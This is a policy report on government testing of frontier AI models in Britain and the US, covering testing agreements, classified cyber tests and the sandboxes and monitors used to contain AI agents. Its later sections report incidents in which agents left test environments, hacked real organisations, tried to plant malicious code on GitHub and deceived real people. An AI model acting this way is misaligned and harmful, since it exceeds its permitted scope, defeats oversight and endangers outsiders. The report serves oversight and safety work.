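In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop ways to evaluate AI while keeping the data, model or questions confidential. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the work will use PySyft and its successors and will inform voluntary standards for measuring AI, including its effects on workers' productivity. The interest in productivity suggests that some of the first uses may involve company data, which is sensitive but much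 less dangerous to leak than test questions about weapons. The announcement does not commit any developer to submit a model.

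## Government testing of advanced models and its move into classified settings, 2023 to 2026

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted its summit on AI safety. Both institutes were meant to test the most capable models, but neither could legally require a company to hand one over, so government testing has depended on agreements with developers. In 2026 the American government moved some of this testing into classified settings.

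### From safety institutes to security testers

The US institute made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to California Insider. NIST, its parent agency, also lists a test that the US and British institutes ran together on a model its developer had not yet released.

Testing what a model knows about weapons requires weapons experts, most of whom work in other parts of government. In November 2024 the US institute brought some of them together in the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, which included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and the Defense Department. Among the Defense Department's participants was the National Security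 Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The members agreed to share expertise and equipment and to work together on writing new tests and attacking models. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and directed it more firmly towards crime and national security, which DSIT called a "reset". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American institute as CAISI, and it became the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. CAISI took its present name, CAISSI, after President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump,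 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Despite its new name, CAISI carried on testing and research much as it had under President Biden, according to two people familiar with the agency cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall was director by May.

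### What each body has to work with

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million | About $15 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Computing | Priority on public supercomputers | Includes equipment shared through TRAINS |
| Work reported by mid-2026 | More than 30 models tested | More than 40 evaluations |
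| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |

The information on the British budget and computing access comes from the AI Security Institute, and the number of models it has tested comes from DSIT (2026). The last two figures for work done are not directly comparable, because a tester can evaluate one model several times.

At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, nearly six times CAISSI's funding. The American total of $15 million combines $10 million from Congress with half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. If none of it went to salaries, it would rent about 3.2 million GPU-hours at the $4.72 an hour that Amazon charged for an H100 in London, or about 360 chips for a year. CAISSI therefore needs computing from other agencies or from developers, while AISI has guaranteed time on Isambard-AI.

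The gap between British and American funding is likely to widen. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and equals almost two years of AISI's existing budget. In Washington, a bill that the House Science Committee considered in June would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. House rules stopped the committee from authorising more. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million, but Transformer reports that it had almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

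### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and testing of models before and after release. The companies often supply model versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through TRAINS.

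According to NIST, the agreements also "support testing in classified environments", which allows for classified tests but does not guarantee them. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further, reporting that the models "will be tested" there. Nuclear weapons experts had already been testing Claude in a top secret environment since 2024.

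NIST said CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading unreleased models, but did not list them. The public examples are mostly of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro with nine public tests covering cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, and with PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software tools in a different programming language. Outsiders can repeat most of these tests, but they cannot repeat those run on unreleased American models, so they cannot judge how thorough those evaluations were.

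Later in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three agreements without explanation, Transformer reported, though NIST's announcement is still online.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is one of the evaluations that outsiders can follow in some detail. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to attack computers and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, testers can't rely on a developer's intentions when choosing which models to examine.

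*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides a piece of text (the flag) in a system with a weakness, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. AISI sorts these exercises into four levels of difficulty. It averaged results over five attempts, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones. At the hardest level, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

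Each exercise tests a single skill, but a real attack may require dozens of steps across several machines, so AISI also uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI gave the leading models ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

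Mythos Preview completed the range three times, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps over all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average hides a wide spread:

(10 × 22) − (3 × 32) = 124 steps in the seven failed attempts

124 ÷ 7 ≈ 18 steps each

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts it completed. In its failed attempts, it got only a little further than Opus 4.6 did on average.

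The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could attack the industrial part.

The ranges were easier than most real targets because they had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI also directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. That conclusion is fair, and ten attempts are too few to support a more exact one, since a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent could plausibly succeed three times in ten.

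The AI Security Institute has since reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three. The improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but the first completion of "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence of progress. Both companies have released newer models since, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

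Performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. AISI expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the best models, and plans new ranges with active monitoring and simulated responses to attacks. These will take more work to build and probably more computing power to run.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Mythos Preview's hacking ability also prompted the US government to act. President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, known as Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

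1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified set of tests of how well models can hack. They also set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and is a "covered frontier model". The director consults CISA and White House officials.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.
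4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules to protect the company's secrets.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. The requested period was 90 days in an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, Tom's Hardware reported. The shorter period burdens companies less but leaves little time for a secret test on an isolated network.

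The threshold concerns only cyber ability, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said in early August that the framework was complete. The Next Web reported that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

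On 4 August, officials discussed the White House's AI model evaluation framework in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The list of companies comes from *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini's sources described the framework as a draft, although the White House called it finished. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

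What is known about individual companies mostly predates the framework:

| Company | Dealings with the US government over its models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testing agreement since 2024; in June 2026 the government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then worked with the company on their security |
| OpenAI | Testing agreement since 2024; limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
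| Google | CAISI agreement in May 2026; gave the government 3.5 Flash Cyber before release |
| Microsoft | CAISI agreement in May 2026; attended the August meeting |
| xAI | CAISI agreement in May 2026 |
| Meta | Attended the August meeting, after the White House had urged it in June to submit models |

Hale (2026) mentions the request to Meta in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. These dealings make wide participation likely, but a company that attends a meeting may not hand over a model, and no company on the list is publicly known to have completed a 30-day review under the framework.

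### How voluntary is it?

The order rules out a mandatory licence or approval before release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, therefore describe the American approach as comparatively light-touch. They add that companies face no penalty under the order for staying out, but may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners if they do.

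Developers cannot refuse designation and can only choose whether to provide access afterwards. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA decides on designation using a test that developers can neither see nor contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). However, the order lets the NSA share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so some may learn more than Koopman feared.

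Events soon after the order made refusal look risky. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it broadly on 9 July after officials agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, describes this sequence as an unofficial licensing system. The center has little sympathy for the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June.

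The criticism is persuasive about how companies are likely to behave. A developer that has watched a rival lose its customers overnight will hesitate to refuse a government request. But the export controls came from separate legal powers that the government would have without the order, so repealing the order would not remove the threat of export controls. A company that declined a 30-day review would not violate the order.

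### Did CAISI have to stop publishing?

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the government put the new order into effect. Transformer later called it simply a stop.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) gives CAISI's work on DeepSeek as an example, because companies could read about the Chinese models' security flaws before choosing a model. Budd also wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together and did not object to the classified tests.

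CAISI later published assessments of two Chinese models with public weights: GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a week after the Journal's report, and GLM-5.3, released in August. NIST also lists a new joint project with AISI. There was therefore no lasting ban on all reports. The evidence fits either a temporary pause or a narrower rule that withholds results on American models but allows reports on Chinese ones. A published CAISI review of an unreleased American model would count against the narrower rule.

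### Open tests at CAISSI, secret tests at the NSA

CAISSI's current role is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It concentrates on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden malicious behaviour. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA has the deciding role in the classified cyber tests, and the Department of Commerce, which oversees NIST, is only consulted.

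Even in unclassified testing, CAISI can keep its questions private and protect a company's secrets under an agreement. It can also hire people without waiting for clearances and compare models on tests that academics can repeat. The NSA can use classified information about real weaknesses and how foreign hackers work, which makes its tests more realistic but much harder to check.

The testing roles of CAISI and the NSA overlap. CAISI's May agreements allow classified tests, and the NSA belongs to TRAINS, which CAISI ran. Both may therefore test the same model's hacking ability and reach different conclusions. CAISI might publish a modest score for a model that the NSA designates as covered, and customers would have no way of knowing why.

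CAISI also lacks influence over what happens after a test. It appears to have tested Anthropic's restricted model days before the government acted, but Transformer reported that a contest among senior officials and business leaders decided the outcome. The reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their models listed vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. AISI's greater resources may explain the difference, or CAISI may have given its findings to the companies privately.

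CAISSI still publishes work on testing methods. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Other testers can use such guidance without seeing classified results.

### Outside assessors

The NSA's director has authority over both the threshold and the decision on whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The people who choose the threshold also apply it, even if it is a bad one, and a developer who disagrees cannot point to a published rule.

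The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. Its examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

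This would probably catch technical errors, such as a test that a model fails because of faulty software. It would protect less well against political pressure, because the centres depend on government contracts, many of them with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A one-week review would also use almost a quarter of the 30 days unless the assessors worked alongside the NSA's testers. The federation considers the added burden manageable.

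It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital or power company that gets a model early can find its own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool, so the choice of partners matters to those left out. Publishing the criteria would not reveal how to attack anyone.

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September also includes outside auditors. They would check whether a company's own controls work, but would have no role in checking the NSA's tests.

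### The case for secret cyber tests

Attackers could learn from detailed hacking tests how to measure and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges. A realistic test might also use an unfixed software flaw, and publishing the test would put every user of that software at risk.

There is also a case for hiding the threshold, because a developer who knew the exact score could train a model to fall just short of it or have it do badly on purpose. Publishing individual scores might show foreign spies which model is most worth stealing.

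None of these reasons requires the government to hide the whole framework. It could publish who makes each decision, how developers can challenge it and how many models it has reviewed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling", according to Forlini. Campus Technology points out that customers and smaller developers cannot tell whether officials treat every company alike.

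AISI's report on Mythos Preview shows what a tester can disclose. It gives the number of attempts, token limits, success rates and the test's main weaknesses, but not solutions to the exercises. Defenders learned that models could now take over a poorly protected network, and AISI used the findings to urge organisations to install updates, control access and keep good records. The NSA could release similar summaries some months after a model's launch, when the model's abilities would be widely known anyway.

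### How Britain gets its models

AISI also relies on voluntary access. DSIT says it has agreements with the major developers, and AISI tests models before and after release. Companies get free expert testing and warning of faults they missed. AISI cannot block a release, and a company that dislikes its findings can decline to cooperate next time. This may make the institute more careful about what it publishes, though its report on Mythos Preview was unflattering to weakly defended companies and gave little reassurance about the model.

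Levi and colleagues consider Britain's arrangement more established than the American one. One organisation, AISI, runs the tests, deals with developers and publishes results, whereas the United States divides these tasks between CAISSI and the security agencies. AISI also has close links to ministers and the intelligence services. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. By November, its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) under that title.

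Britain's greatest difficulty is that most of the models it wants to test are American. The June export controls show that the US government can restrict access regardless of what a company has agreed with the British government. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose its early access to the models it most needs to test, and neither its new funding nor its guaranteed time on British supercomputers would replace that access.

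## When agents left their test environments, summer and autumn 2026

Most of the protections around a sensitive test keep outsiders away from its questions, data and model weights, but incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that outsiders also need protection from the models being tested. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations. In Anthropic's cases, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Britain's AISI had a similar incident in July after deliberately giving its agents internet access.

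### AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July

AISI was comparing a new cyber range, or simulated network, with an existing one. Seven models made 122 runs in all, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August. AISI used virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems, but let the agents use the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking.

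Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, including trying to insert malicious code into public software, deceiving real people and leaving material that later agents used.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

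Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in about one run in five, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and some agents built on what earlier ones had left, so the runs were not independent. The other five models averaged about nine runs each. A model that went beyond the scope in 10 per cent of its runs would still have a 39 per cent chance of completing nine runs without doing so.

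### Detection and harm

AISI responded quickly after its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so the first actions may have gone unnoticed for about three days. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Such monitoring might have blocked the actions.

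AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It worked with the software-sharing site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had interacted with. A maintainer of one targeted project had refused the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, had opened it only in a secure environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

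No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. The machines protected AISI, but not the people whom the agents could reach through the permitted connection.

### Mistakes in the test's design

In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. This is only part of the explanation, because agents also broke rules in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

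AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because earlier models had not clearly needed such instructions. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with those models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its early evidence was mixed. The answer affects how worrying the agents' conduct is but makes little difference to how a test environment should be built, because outsiders need the same protection whether or not an agent believes they are real.

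AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and strengthened its security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its evaluations, though some security work remained. The cyber ranges had lacked the detailed network controls that AISI already used in its other evaluations. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

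The interruption lasted about two months, twice the 30 days the American framework allows for testing a model before release. A tester that has to stop for that long could miss a model's entire pre-release period.

### Realism and containment

A real attacker can look up software flaws and download tools. An agent tested without internet access can't, so it may fail because it lacks a program, and officials may wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill. But an agent with internet access can harm people during the test. The problem gets worse as models improve, because officials most need realistic tests of the models that are most dangerous to connect.

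Simulated networks give testers some realism without a real target. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software, though not every AISI range has all three. But a simulated target does not by itself contain an agent, as the July runs showed. The connection to the outside world is a separate choice:

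| Test design | Realism | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, open internet | High, because agents can find information and tools as attackers do | High, because agents can reach anyone online |
| Simulated network, restricted connection | Fairly high if the approved sites provide what the task needs | Lower, but dependent on which sites are approved and what agents can do there |
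| Simulated network, no internet | Moderate, because testers must supply every tool and may omit one | Low if the connection is really off |
| Full isolation on separate hardware | Moderate, with slower updates because staff must carry files in | Lowest |

A restricted connection would probably have met AISI's needs in July. Agents needed the internet to download tools, so AISI could in principle have let them download files but not post anything. A list of approved sites would not have been enough by itself, because people use GitHub both to download tools and to work with strangers.

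Removing the connection is safer only if testers confirm that it is gone. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the models had a live connection but were told that nothing was real, which may have given them less reason for restraint. Testers can reduce this risk by checking from inside the environment, before they start an agent, that outside addresses are unreachable.

One argument for open access is that an isolated test would probably have missed the most important finding in July. AISI says it had never before seen an agent target real people with social engineering (manipulating someone into helping an attack). It says it exists to find such behaviour in controlled evaluations, but this test was less controlled than that suggests, because its operators learned what was happening from a security alert. A safer test could use staff or other AI models as the targets, though it would be less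 realistic if the agent recognised them as actors.

AISI has also made its simulations harder. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strengthened defences and no planted route for an attacker. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, identifies the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra and describes the range as the most difficult AISI had built. This is stronger evidence of hacking ability than breaking into a network with a deliberate weakness, because the models had to find their own way in.

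### The October 2026 guidance

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded to the summer's incidents with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026); CAISSI wrote for NIST. The guidance is voluntary, although the NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt it. It is mainly for organisations that train or test capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the guidance is particularly relevant to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

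The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's rules or security measures. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. The NSA's press release instead refers to actions "with real-world impacts", so a company that read only the release might fail to record an incident that stayed on its own network. The full guidance also covers near misses.

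It groups ten practices into five stages. AISI's incident came before the guidance, but it shows what each stage means in practice:

| Stage | What the guidance recommends | AISI's July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond | Open internet access, with no explicit ban on deceiving people |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors | An alert up to three days after the first action |
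| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; stop the activity | All runs ended within an hour of the alert |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting | Highest-risk cyber tests paused; most evaluations resumed about two months later |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public | GitHub and other affected parties contacted; public account a week after detection |

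AISI did much better after the alert than before it, and most of the technical detail in the guidance is about preparation. Under the guidance, agents should have access only to what their task requires, preferably through a list of approved addresses and a monitored gateway. Testers should limit communication between agents and use computers set up for a single test, which would make it harder for one agent to help the next. They should also expect agents to often find and exploit set-up mistakes.

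The guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to Johnson. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress that developers now rely almost entirely on AI monitors because the tests produce too much data for people to read. A gateway that blocks unapproved addresses would help, because it works whether or not anyone reads the agent's output. The guidance also recommends that executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have explained the risks.

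Other governments have taken a similar approach. Australian guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends using short-lived credentials and practising how to shut tests down, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. Britain's AISI wants to help develop shared technical standards but does not seek to impose requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

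### Who has to be told

For the reporting stage, the guidance recommends that organisations notify the government and coordinate with affected parties. It also recommends setting up a channel in advance for outsiders to report incidents. These steps are voluntary, so the guidance sets no penalty for an organisation that tells nobody.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response and investigate the cause. This deadline would get officials involved sooner, but it would not have shortened the three days before AISI's alert in July, because it would start only when the developer noticed the problem.

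*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is reasonable, because the guidance is mainly for the organisations that run agents, and victims may depend on those organisations to warn them. It is also unsettled what model developers, the organisations that deploy models, and users should each do. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists this question as further work. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents.

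### AISI's outside review

The guidance recommends working with independent auditors. Critics cited by Johnson complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established cybersecurity firms. AISI said in August that it too intended to use METR, to review the July incident, and that the two were still settling the scope.

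METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents worked together over several days to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR also runs its own agent tests, and it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during them (METR, 2026). This experience helps METR understand how such tests go wrong, but a security firm might be better at judging AISI's network controls.

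By early December 2026, METR did not appear to have published a review of the incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI). In October, AISI published its own study, which may help explain why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. But AISI cannot independently judge its own decision to leave the connection open or the controls it has added since.
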